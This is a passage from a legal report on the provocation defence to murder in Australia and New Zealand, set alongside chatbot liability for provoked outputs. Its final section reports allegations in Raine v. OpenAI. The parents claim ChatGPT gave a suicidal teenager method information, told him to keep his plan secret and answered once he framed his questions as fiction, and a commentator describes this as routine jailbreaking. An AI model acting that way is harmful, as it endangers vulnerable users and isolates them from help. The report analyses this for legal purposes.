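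A victim's reputation can suffer in this way even when the defence fails. Clayton Weatherston, a university tutor in New Zealand, killed his former girlfriend Sophie Elliott in 2008, inflicting more than 200 wounds. At his trial in 2009, he testified for days that she had insulted him and attacked him with scissors. The jury convicted him of murder. Public anger at how the trial had treated Elliott helped persuade Parliament to repeal the defence later that year.

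In *Provocation no excuse for murder* (2007), New Zealand's Law Commission had already recommended repealing the defence. It considered intentional killing in anger never excusable.

### Anger, fear and sexual advances

The loss-of-control requirement favours sudden anger over fear, and critics add that the anger is often more controlled than it looks. One participant in the Victorian consultations said that a man who is violent towards his partner is usually not violent towards his employer, because he knows he would lose his job. If he can choose whom to attack, his violence looks like a way of controlling his partner.

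The other complaint is about what men count as provocation. Howe asked how, in a supposedly civilized society, wanting to leave a relationship could provoke anyone to kill. Morgan noticed that judges who kept provocation from the jury in such cases tended to emphasize that the woman was leaving, while judges who let the jury consider it tended to emphasize sex.

Malcolm Green, the defendant in *Green v The Queen* (1997), beat and stabbed his friend Donald Gillies to death. He said that Gillies had made a sexual advance, getting into bed with him and touching him. The first jury convicted Green of murder. The High Court, by three votes to two, ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from considering Green's belief that his father had sexually abused his sisters, which might have made the advance seem more serious to him. The second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

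Justice Kirby, one of the dissenters, asked what would become of the law if every woman who received a non-violent advance could kill the man and plead provocation. The decision did not mean that any such advance was enough to establish the defence. But Gillies, like Julie Ramage, could not dispute what his killer said about him. In 1998 a New South Wales government working party recommended excluding non-violent homosexual advances from the defence.

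### Who raised the defence, and how often it worked

The Victorian Law Reform Commission compared its own study with one by its predecessor, the Law Reform Commission of Victoria, and one by the Judicial Commission of New South Wales. The numbers are small, especially for women.

| Place and period | Men who raised provocation | Women who raised provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 1981–87 | 65: 42 convicted of manslaughter, 13 of murder, 6 acquitted | 10: 6 convicted of manslaughter, 3 acquitted |
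| New South Wales, 1990–93 | 10: 4 convicted of manslaughter, 6 of murder | 3: all convicted of manslaughter |
| Victoria, 1997–2001 | 24: at least 7 convicted of manslaughter because of provocation | 3: all convicted of murder |

(The first row leaves out four men and one woman whose outcomes the Commission does not give.)

The most recent study covered 182 people accused of homicide. Twelve of the 24 men had killed in the context of a sexual relationship, and four of those 12 succeeded with the defence. The Judicial Commission's figures for 1990 to 2004 cover more people but combine provocation with diminished responsibility and excessive self-defence. Of 897 homicide defendants, 232 raised one of these partial defences and 156 received a reduced sentence as a result.

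The predecessor commission concluded from the 1981–87 figures that provocation was not biased against women. Men raised it more often after killing other men than after killing women. It failed in 36% of the cases where a man had killed a woman, compared with 12% where he had killed a man. All eight women who raised it in a domestic context succeeded.

Howe replied that the study had not examined what the alleged provocation was. Rebecca Bradfield did examine this in her research on killings between partners in Australia from 1980 to 2000. Of the 15 men who succeeded with provocation, eight relied on their partner's infidelity or departure, and another 17 men tried that argument and failed. The women who succeeded had all suffered physical violence from the men they killed. Counting all these successes as equivalent hides this difference.

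The figures therefore support the claim that men and women used the defence in different circumstances. They do not show that women who raised it did worse than men, because the 1997–2001 results conflict with the earlier ones. Success was also not common everywhere. New Zealand's Law Commission found that provocation succeeded in only four of 81 murder cases over five years, although two of those four involved an alleged homosexual advance.

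### The case for keeping it

The most sympathetic defendants are women who kill men who have abused them for years. They may fail to prove self-defence. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Recognising family violence in homicide defences* explains that courts have traditionally associated that defence with a single spontaneous encounter, such as a pub brawl. Bradfield's study included 65 women who had killed violent partners. Self-defence went to the jury in 21 of those cases and led to nine acquittals, while provocation succeeded for 10 of the 11 women who raised it at trial. A group of community legal centres in Victoria therefore opposed abolishing provocation until it was shown that such women could rely on self-defence.

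Critics reply that these women need a better law of self-defence. A woman who kills to escape serious violence may deserve an acquittal, which provocation cannot give her. The Victorian Law Reform Commission wanted to widen self-defence and let experts explain family violence to juries. It also noted that more of the women in Bradfield's research avoided a murder conviction through lack of intent to kill or seriously injure than through provocation. This is a good reason to reform self-defence first, but it does little to help a woman who is tried before the reform works.

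In the Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Review of particular criminal defences* (2025), Legal Aid Queensland argued for keeping the provocation defence to protect other vulnerable defendants, including young people and people with cognitive impairments. A defence barrister warned against judging the whole defence by its most grotesque cases.

Supporters of the defence also argue that a provoked killer should not bear the stigma of a murder conviction. James Duffy, in his *Submission to the Queensland Law Reform Commission* (2025), accepts that such a killer may be less blameworthy but would still convict him of murder. He would abolish Queensland's mandatory life sentence so that the judge could adjust the penalty. The Victorian Law Reform Commission questioned why anger should reduce murder to manslaughter when someone who kills out of compassion must rely on a lighter sentence.

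Many people told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that they would rather have 12 members of the community decide how much blame a killer deserves than leave it to one judge. Others pointed out that judges, unlike juries, must give reasons, so the public can look for sexism, racism or homophobia in how they sentence.

But sentencing decisions are harder to find than appeal judgments, and Morgan worried that judges might keep treating jealousy as an excuse where few people would notice. She wanted any repeal to state clearly that sexual jealousy is generally irrelevant to sentence. A replacement offence can also cause problems. When Victoria abolished provocation in 2005, it created an offence called defensive homicide. The criminologist Kate Fitz-Gibbon later examined every case involving the offence and found its operation "problematic and unintended", according to Deakin University's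 *Victorian Government proposal to abolish defensive homicide will remove stain*.

Some supporters of the defence would keep it but exclude separation, infidelity and non-violent sexual advances. Howe dismissed the English Law Commission's 2004 proposals as mere tinkering, and *Reformist Tinkering* (2022) applies the same phrase to Queensland and New South Wales. Duffy thinks Queensland's amendments have made its law more complicated without making anyone more confident in it.

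### Blame and causal relevance

Most critics would still let a court consider what the victim did. New Zealand's Law Commission said judges could consider mitigating circumstances when sentencing a provoked killer. The Victorian Law Reform Commission wanted juries to hear more about the dead person when the accused claimed self-defence after a history of family violence. The critics therefore object only to certain uses of evidence about the victim.

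A victim's conduct is causally relevant if it helps explain why the harm happened. Julie Ramage's decision to leave was causally relevant, because her husband might not have killed her if she had stayed, but she was entitled to leave. To blame her, a court would have to find that she had done something wrong and that this wrong made her partly responsible for her own death. Even if she did taunt him, it doesn't follow that she shares responsibility for being strangled.

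The same distinction explains why, when a woman is tried for killing a man who abused her, the jury should hear evidence of his violence. The evidence helps them understand the danger she faced and judge whether her response was reasonable, without requiring them to decide whether he deserved to die.

Those who see provocation as an excuse can argue that the victim's conduct should reduce the killer's liability because of the killer's state of mind, without blaming the victim. This is a good answer to the charge of victim-blaming in principle, but the jury must also decide how serious the provocation was, which gives defence lawyers a reason to make the dead person's behaviour look as bad as possible. Nourse's "warranted excuse" offers some protection by requiring a wrong that the law condemns, but the killer may still be the only witness to that wrong.

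The causal relevance of a victim's conduct also depends on how far back a court looks. In *R v Allwood* (1975), a man took a loaded rifle to see his former partner, asked why she had left him and how often she had slept with her new partner, and shot her after she answered. The Victorian appeal court held that he could not rely on answers he had set out to obtain. If the court had considered only what happened from her answers onward, she might have seemed to have provoked him.

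In case A, a court could likewise find that the user helped to produce the chatbot's answer by pretending to write a short story, without finding that she was to blame for her injury. In case B, the victim is a stranger, so blaming the user does not mean blaming the victim.

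## Abolition in Australia and what took its place

Tasmania, Victoria, Western Australia and South Australia have abolished provocation as a partial defence to murder. New South Wales has narrowed it, and the two mainland territories have kept it. Queensland's government has received a recommendation to repeal it but has not yet acted.

In all four states that abolished the defence, a jury can no longer reduce murder to manslaughter because of provocation, but a judge can still consider it when passing sentence. The legislatures decided that provocation should not change the verdict, without denying that some provoked killers are less to blame. This suggests that a user's conduct might affect a developer's penalty even if it should not affect the finding of wrongdoing.

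### The four states that abolished it

Tasmania was the first Australian state to abolish the provocation defence, in 2003. Its government argued that people who plead provocation meant to kill, and that the requirement of suddenness suited male patterns of aggression. It also thought the defence had lost its original purpose, since Tasmania no longer had a mandatory sentence for murder.

Victoria followed in 2005, on the recommendation of its Law Reform Commission. Hunter and Tyson (2017), in *The Implementation of Feminist Law Reforms*, explain that the Commission was particularly concerned about men who killed women for exercising a personal right, such as leaving a relationship or starting a new one. The Commission thought people should control their behaviour even when provoked, and that judges could deal with different degrees of blame at sentencing. Judges could already do this because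 Victoria had no mandatory life sentence. The Act that abolished provocation also rewrote self-defence, allowed evidence about the social context of family violence, and created a new offence called defensive homicide.

Western Australia abolished the defence in 2008. Its law reform commission had linked abolition to more flexible sentencing, and Parliament enacted both together. Life imprisonment is now the presumptive sentence for murder. A judge can impose a shorter term if life would be clearly unjust and the offender is unlikely to endanger the community after release.

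South Australia passed its abolition Act in 2020, and it took effect in 2021. The government's main reason was the "gay panic" defence, in which a man blames his violence on another man's sexual advance. It also said provocation was biased in favour of men. Unlike the other three states, South Australia still has a mandatory life sentence for murder, so a judge can take provocation into account only when deciding how long the murderer must wait for parole. Almost everyone the English Law Commission consulted had opposed abolishing provocation while murder carried a mandatory life sentence.

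### Extreme provocation in New South Wales

After the Singh case, a parliamentary committee in New South Wales recommended a defence of "gross provocation", based on the English Law Commission's 2004 proposal. The government chose a stricter version, "extreme provocation", which Parliament enacted in 2014. The stated aim was to stop men from relying on jealousy or a partner's departure, while keeping a partial defence for people who kill after serious abuse.

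Section 23 of the state's Crimes Act now has four requirements:

- The killing was a response to something the dead person did to the accused or that affected the accused.
- What the dead person did was a serious indictable offence, which means a crime punishable by at least five years in prison.
- It caused the accused to lose self-control.
- It could have caused an ordinary person to lose self-control to the extent of intending to kill or seriously injure the dead person.

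A non-violent sexual advance is not enough for the defence, and neither is conduct that the accused incited to create an excuse for violence. The provocation need not have happened immediately before the killing. The jury must ignore the accused's self-induced intoxication, and the prosecution still has to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

The second requirement narrows the defence most. Adultery, insults and leaving a relationship are not crimes, so the defence no longer covers them. This is close to Nourse's "warranted excuse" and shares its weakness, since the killer may be the only witness to the wrong. The requirement can also exclude an abused woman whose partner controlled her without committing any single serious crime. That gap has probably narrowed since July 2024, when coercive control of an intimate partner became an offence in New South Wales with a maximum sentence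 of seven years.

### The two territories

The Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory both keep a wider defence. The dead person's conduct must have caused the accused to lose self-control and been capable of making an ordinary person intend to kill or do serious harm. The conduct need not have been a crime, and grossly insulting words can be enough. A non-violent sexual advance is not enough on its own, but the jury can consider it together with other conduct. That restriction came from the same concern about "gay panic" that later led South Australia to abolish the defence.

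Unlike the Australian Capital Territory, the Northern Territory has a mandatory life sentence for murder, which gives it a reason to keep a partial defence. In 2006 it repealed its equivalent of provocation as a defence to assault, according to the Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Final Report (Volume 2)* (2025).

The provocation statutes in New South Wales and both territories require the provoking conduct to come from the person killed. A defendant who was provoked by one person and killed another would normally fall outside them.

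### Queensland's section 304

Section 304 of Queensland's Criminal Code applies to a person who kills "in the heat of passion" after sudden provocation, before the anger has time to subside. The courts interpret it using the common law's ordinary-person test. They do not ask whether an ordinary person would have killed in the same manner or calmed down sooner.

The Queensland Law Reform Commission first examined the defence in 2008. The government had told it not to consider changing the mandatory life sentence, and the Commission recommended narrowing the defence instead of repealing it. Parliament made most of the changes in 2011. A defendant can no longer rely on words alone, or on anything the dead person did to end or change their domestic relationship, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Parliament also shifted the burden of proof, so the defendant must now show that the defence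 probably applies. In 2017 it added an exclusion for unwanted sexual advances.

The High Court considered the relationship exclusion in *Peniamina v The Queen* (2020). Arona Peniamina believed that his wife was having an affair. By his account, she picked up a knife during an argument and cut his hand when he grabbed the blade, and he then lost control and killed her. He said that her conduct with the knife had provoked him, not any change in their relationship. The High Court held, three to two, that the exclusion applied only to the conduct the defendant relied on, so it did not matter that the argument had been about the relationship. At a second trial, the jury convicted him of manslaughter.

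A Queensland government taskforce on women's safety thought this interpretation had defeated the purpose of the 2011 changes. The case also shows why a list of exclusions is hard to enforce: a killing at the end of a relationship often follows a quarrel in which several things happened, and the defendant can cite one that Parliament did not exclude as the provocation.

### The 2025 report

The Queensland Law Reform Commission delivered its final report on December 1, 2025 to the attorney-general, Deb Frecklington, who tabled it in April 2026. The report contains 36 recommendations. Its summary volume, *Just, clear and modern* (2025), sets out those on provocation.

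The Commission recommends repealing the defence in section 304 and two complete defences, which lead to an acquittal. One is provocation to assault. The other allows reasonably necessary force to stop someone from repeating a provocative insult, provided the force is not intended or likely to kill or seriously injure.

In their place, courts would have to consider at sentencing whether the victim had provoked the offender. Police and prosecutors would also have to consider provocation when deciding whether a charge or prosecution is in the public interest, and the government would run an education campaign about the changes.

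A duty to consider provocation in sentencing would have little effect on murder under the present law, because the judge must impose life imprisonment with at least 20 years before parole. The Commission would keep the life sentence but make 20 years the standard period before parole for a murder of medium seriousness, and let judges set a shorter or longer one. Without this change, a provoked killer who would now be convicted of manslaughter would face at least 20 years in prison, however grave the provocation.

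The Commission gives several reasons for repeal. Men use the defence after killing partners out of anger or jealousy, or as part of a pattern of control. An investigation and trial can focus on the victim's behaviour. The Commission also found that the scientific and medical evidence does not support the idea that ordinary people lose control and kill. In its 2025 consultation paper, it repeated the Victorian commission's comparison with people who kill out of compassion. The Queensland Human Rights Commission supported repeal, arguing that these killings arbitrarily deprive people of life and that the defence works against the right to equality.

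In its consultation paper, the Commission accepted that provocation may work properly in a small number of cases, some of which would probably come under its wider version of self-defence. It also proposed a new partial defence for people who kill someone who has subjected them to serious domestic violence. The defence would apply only if they believed they needed to use force against a threat of death or serious harm, but reacted unreasonably. Some abused women could then rely on it instead of provocation, without having to show that they lost self-control.

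### What Queenslanders thought

The Commission relied heavily on a study of community attitudes. According to the Commission's *Review publications* page, academics from the Australian National University surveyed 2,500 Queenslanders and held focus groups with 58 people.

In one scenario, a man killed his female partner because he thought she was having an affair. Asked about the right outcome, 83.6% of respondents chose murder, 15.1% chose manslaughter, and fewer than 1% chose an acquittal. In another scenario, a victim of domestic violence killed an abusive partner, and 64% chose manslaughter while 16% chose an acquittal.

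These answers are strong evidence that Queenslanders do not want jealousy to reduce murder to manslaughter, but weaker evidence for abolishing the whole defence, because suspected infidelity is one of the least sympathetic reasons for pleading it. A respondent who would convict the jealous man of murder might think differently about a father who killed his child's rapist. The second scenario also suggests that many people accept partial defences in principle. The researchers found that the public did not support a mandatory life sentence for murder, but the Commission decided to keep it.

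The evidence on assault is more divided. Respondents did not support provocation as a defence where the victim was at risk of significant injury, which leaves their view of minor assaults unclear. QLS Proctor's *DFV at forefront in defences review* (2024) reports that Indigenous participants were more likely to sympathize with a person who reacted to provocation in public. One speaker it quotes attributed this to experiences of racism and harassment, and said that distrust of the authorities made calling security seem less safe.

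In February 2025 the Commission proposed barring the assault defences only in domestic violence cases. The final report goes further. Under its recommendations, some people whom a court would now acquit would instead be convicted and given a lighter sentence. The proposed guidance to police and prosecutors might keep the most minor cases out of court, depending on how they used it.

### The government's response

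InDaily Qld's *Murder, or self-defence?* (2026) reported in April that the attorney-general would consider the recommendations before making any changes. No government response or bill appears to have followed by early December 2026, so section 304 remains in force.

Two clauses of the Commission's draft bill repeal the provocation defences, but none covers provocation in sentencing, so Parliament would have to work out the wording. The recommendation on sentencing refers only to "provocation of an offender by their victim". It does not exclude infidelity or the end of a relationship, which section 304 is meant to do. If Parliament copied the recommendation's wording without adding limits, a judge might have to consider an argument that the present law would usually keep from the jury.

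### Defensive homicide in Victoria

Victoria's replacement for provocation went wrong after 2005. The Victorian Law Reform Commission had recommended a partial defence of excessive self-defence, partly because abolishing provocation might leave abused women who killed with no partial defence if they were not fully acquitted. The government instead created the offence of defensive homicide, which covered people who killed because they believed they had to act to prevent death or really serious injury, but had no reasonable grounds for that belief. The maximum sentence was 20 years.

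According to the Queensland Law Reform Commission, courts convicted 25 men and three women of the offence. A Victorian government review in 2013 found that most offenders were men who had killed other men, often when one or both were drunk or had taken drugs. The offence therefore did little for the women it was meant to help. Self-defence may have been available to all three women, two of whom had pleaded guilty. A woman who might have been acquitted at trial could plead guilty to the lesser offence because she feared a murder conviction.

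Luke Middendorp's case caused the greatest outcry. He had repeatedly been violent to his partner, Jade Bownds, who was much smaller than him, and he killed her by stabbing her in the back. He said that she had come at him with a knife. The jury's verdict of defensive homicide meant it accepted, or at least could not rule out, that he believed he was in serious danger. Critics thought an offence designed partly for victims of domestic violence had given a violent man a new way to avoid a murder conviction.

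Victoria abolished defensive homicide in 2014 and made self-defence easier for abused people to use. Some groups feared that more abused women would be convicted of murder. Research by Nash and Dioso-Villa, which the Queensland Commission cites, found that none of the women prosecuted in Victoria for killing an abusive partner between 2010 and 2020 was convicted of murder. This is reassuring, although defensive homicide was available for almost half of that period. Most of the women pleaded guilty to manslaughter instead of arguing self-defence at trial, so the risk of a murder conviction may have discouraged them from seeking an acquittal.

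Queensland's proposed partial defence has a similar purpose but a narrower scope. It would apply only if the dead person had committed serious domestic violence against the defendant, which would exclude most fights between drunken men. A man like Middendorp could still claim that his partner was the abuser. The Commission acknowledges that authorities often misidentify victims as perpetrators, particularly Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women.

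### Provocation in sentencing after abolition

Critics had warned that after abolition men might make the same excuses to the sentencing judge instead. Hunter and Tyson tested this by reading Victorian judgments from the ten years after the reform. They found 61 sentences for men who had killed a female partner or a male sexual rival, and 15 appeals. They recorded each argument about provocation or loss of control and how the judge responded.

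Judges accepted that provocation and loss of control reduced the offender's blame in only five of the 61 cases. Jealousy or alleged infidelity came up in 21 cases and helped the offender in two. In one, the offender's mental illness was the most important factor. In the other, *R v Budimir* (2013), the judge accepted that an affair had in some sense provoked a man to kill his wife's new partner, but called the reduction in blame "not large". Hunter and Tyson thought this reduction had little or no effect on the sentence.

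Appeal judges were more receptive. In *Felicite v R* (2011), a man stabbed his wife to death the day after she said she was leaving him for someone else. The Court of Appeal said a spontaneous killing caused by strong emotions in a domestic relationship might deserve a lesser sentence, even if the facts would not have met the old test for provocation. But it also said violence against a partner called for strong condemnation, and refused to reduce Felicite's sentence.

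In *McPhee v R* (2014), the same court did reduce a sentence. McPhee said he had "snapped" and stabbed his wife after she told him she no longer loved or trusted him. The trial judge had found that she did nothing to provoke him. The appeal judges did not rely expressly on provocation, but they placed the killing in the lowest category of seriousness for murder. Hunter and Tyson thought these two decisions encouraged defence lawyers to keep blaming victims. They added that a study of appeals alone would have made the reform look much worse.

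The sentencing researchers Felicity Stewart and Arie Freiberg had proposed a test to prevent this. A court would ask whether the victim's conduct gave the offender a justifiable sense of being wronged, judged partly by principles of equality. A woman's decision to leave could not meet the test, because she has an equal right to decide how to live. The main question would no longer be whether the offender lost self-control.

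The court applied this test in *R v Freeman* (2015). Freeman, who had been sexually abused as a child, killed a woman after she asked him during sex what it was like to have sex with a 13-year-old. He took this as an accusation that he had abused a child, and there seems to have been no basis for it. The judge found that he had lost control and that his sense of being wronged was justifiable. Freeman received the same total sentence as Felicite but could apply for parole after 15 years instead of 16.

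### Whether victim-blaming moved to sentencing

Hunter and Tyson conclude that the reform largely met its aims, since men's excuses rarely affected their sentences. But judges continued to use phrases such as "crime of passion" and "loss of control", often while rejecting the argument. In *R v Brooks* (2008), the judge found that the offender had suddenly lost self-control, although nobody knew what had started the quarrel. Victoria's sentencing manual still cited cases from before abolition and contained the comment that provocative conduct might take someone out of the class of "innocent victims".

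Some judges openly rejected these ideas when sentencing. Justice Betty King told one killer that women "are not chattels" and that his wife had been entitled to leave him without saying where she was going.

Moving provocation to sentencing also usually shifts the burden of proof. James Ramage had benefited from an account that the prosecution could not disprove, but at sentencing the offender normally has to prove a mitigating fact. The Tasmanian appeal court applied this rule to provocation in *Tyne v Tasmania* (2005). In several of the Victorian cases, there were no other witnesses and the judge declined to find that the victim had provoked the killing, although the offender could still attack her character.

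The study does not compare these sentences with those from before the reform, and it leaves out women who killed. It also begins after conviction, so it cannot show whether prosecutors accepted some manslaughter pleas because they expected a jury to sympathize with a provoked man.

Queensland's proposals would explicitly require prosecutors to consider provocation at that earlier stage. A sentencing judge must give reasons in open court, and either side can appeal. A decision not to prosecute an assault may involve just as much judgment about the victim's behaviour, but the victim might never learn what that judgment was.

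## When the user is the person harmed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their lawsuit resembles case A more than the Chinese prosecutions do, because the user was also the person harmed and presented some of his requests as research for fiction. OpenAI blames his "misuse" of the product.

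### What the parents allege

The parents' *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. Most rest on negligence or strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The parents say OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with features designed to make users emotionally dependent on it. They list a memory that stored personal details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt, and replies that kept conversations going. They also say OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release the model in May 2024.

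Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and loneliness. His parents allege that it later gave him detailed information about suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note to his family. In one exchange, he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep the plan within their conversation.

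According to the parents, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16. Yet the last image he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. If these figures are right, OpenAI had plenty of warning, but its systems also missed an important sign.

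TechCrunch's *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit* reports that the parents later amended their claim to allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide prevention off its list of disallowed content and told the model only to "take care in risky situations". Between January and April, Adam went from dozens of chats a day to 300, and the share containing self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%. This timing is consistent with the parents' theory, but also with Adam's condition getting worse for other reasons.

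They also argue that OpenAI could have done more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's answer, filed on November 25, 2025, attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The filing also called his use unauthorized, unintended, unforeseeable and improper.

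OpenAI argued in part that the full chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, Carrier Management reported. Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

The rest concerns the terms of use, which prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm and tell them not to treat the output as their only source of facts. Users also may not "bypass any protective measures", a term quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

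The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, even arguing that Adam broke the rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but the parents say that ChatGPT typically offered help and then carried on with the conversation. Both accounts can be true, so a jury would have to decide whether repeated referrals were an adequate response to a boy who kept returning to the subject.

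A month before it filed its answer, OpenAI asked the family for documents about Adam's memorial service. The request covered videos, photographs, eulogies and "invitation or attendance lists or guestbooks", according to a document seen by the Financial Times and quoted in Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

### Misuse and foreseeability

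A manufacturer has to design for the ways people will actually use its product. A chair maker, for example, should expect customers to stand on its chairs. The misuse defence is therefore narrow. California's standard jury instructions require the defendant to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore be treated as the sole cause of the harm.

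Only one of the words OpenAI used to describe Adam's conduct, "unforeseeable", meets this test. A use can be unauthorized or improper and still be easy to foresee. OpenAI's rules are evidence of what it foresaw, because it would hardly have prohibited requests for self-harm advice, or attempts to get round its safeguards, unless it expected some users to make them.

OpenAI also made a damaging admission on the day the parents sued. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). Its example was a chatbot that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

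The admission makes it harder to attribute the failure to extraordinary use, because long conversations with a chatbot are ordinary. The parents say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage them. But OpenAI published the statement more than four months after Adam died, and the statement does not establish when the company learned of the problem. The parents will need internal documents or testimony to show what OpenAI knew, or should have known, while Adam was using ChatGPT.

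OpenAI's best argument on misuse is that Adam said his questions were for a story. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observed in *For All Issues So Triable* that the parents' own complaint shows Adam "routinely jailbroke the model" this way. He also noted that the complaint quotes none of the model's attempts to direct Adam to help. Ball, a frequent critic of American tort law, nonetheless thought the lawsuit was clearly not frivolous. He left open whether OpenAI could reasonably have prevented the harm.

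The opposing view is that this was ordinary use, since writers often ask chatbots about dark subjects, and that a safeguard is weak if a teenager can get past it by mentioning a character. Adam's parents also say that ChatGPT suggested the idea, by telling him that it could help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle" and that it was also there if he was asking for personal reasons. They say that when it later resisted a question, he replied that he was building a character, and it answered.

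If that account is accurate, the answer was not a provoked output in this report's sense. Adam wrote one short sentence of a kind the system had invited, whereas the user in case B spent an evening trying one technique after another. Ball's word "routinely" suggests a more sustained effort by Adam. The full transcripts should show how often he used the fictional framing and whether he had tried it before ChatGPT mentioned it.

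A safeguard that is easy to bypass can also count against the company. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly over unfounded safety claims. Some also point out in their complaints that its guardrails are easy to circumvent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI treats a bypassed safeguard as evidence of the user's misconduct, but the states use it to show that the product was less safe than advertised.

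Even if the misuse defence fails, the parents must still prove that ChatGPT was defective or that OpenAI was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue, among other things, that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI can reply that no model catches every disguised request, and that refusing all such requests would make ChatGPT useless to novelists.

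Later results weaken that reply somewhat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model met the company's standards in 91% of its tests on suicide, up from 77%, and was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The company could clearly build a safer model by then, but these results don't show whether it could have done so when it released GPT-4o 17 months earlier.

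### Suicide as a superseding cause

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, so the defendant was not liable for the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that a negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained. Under the same decision, a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

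This rule explains why Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter so much to OpenAI. If he was already ill and ChatGPT made little difference, its replies did not produce the condition that led to his death. The parents must show that the conversations made his condition substantially worse.

The outcome may also depend on whether the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. Hospitals can have such a duty towards their patients. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot company has an even weaker relationship with its users than the counsellors had with the young man. The parents would reply that ChatGPT not only failed to refer Adam to someone but also gave him information and discouraged him from talking to his family.

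Under English law, a defendant who had a duty to protect someone can be liable even when that person deliberately harms himself. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a man whom the police knew to be a suicide risk took his own life in his cell. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to prevent it. The court halved the damages because he had been of sound mind. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man took his own life after an accident at work had left him severely depressed. The court held his employer liable and declined to reduce the damages.

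*Reeves* is closer to a partial defence than the misuse defence is. The police were still liable for failing in their duty, and the dead man's choice only reduced the damages they had to pay.

### How much fault a teenager in crisis can bear

California also allows this kind of reduction. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), its Supreme Court applied comparative fault to strict product liability, so a jury that finds a product defective can still reduce the damages for the user's carelessness. Adam's share of the fault, if any, would reduce what his parents recover for his death. OpenAI can therefore ask for a reduction even if its misuse defense fails.

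The size of that reduction would depend partly on his age. California law compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. Provocation law made a similar allowance for young defendants in *Camplin*.

Negligence law treats mental illness less consistently, but some courts refuse to blame a patient for behaviour that the defendant had a duty to prevent. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court did not allow a hospital to rely on a suicidal patient's own negligence, because the hospital's duty of care included preventing her from harming herself. Provocation law is stricter with the killer, whose abnormal condition cannot lower the standard of self-control under *Holley*.

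Whether *Cowan* would help the Raines depends on whether OpenAI had a duty comparable to a hospital's. A hospital has accepted responsibility for a particular patient, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. But if OpenAI knew Adam's age and had flagged hundreds of messages, it knew far more about his condition than a manufacturer usually knows about a customer's.

Adam's age also makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on its terms of use. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and lets their heirs do so if the minor dies. Ball thought a judge might well set aside the liability shield in OpenAI's terms, with uncertain consequences for the rest of the industry. Even without a binding contract, OpenAI could cite its warnings as evidence of what Adam had been told.

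### The coordinated California cases

No court appears to have ruled on any of these defences in *Raine* by early December 2026. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into a proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported combining the cases, but Adam's father opposed it. The order paused the cases and blocked further challenges to the pleadings until a judge was assigned.

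The proceeding has since grown. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers said at a July hearing that the number of lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation could last for years.

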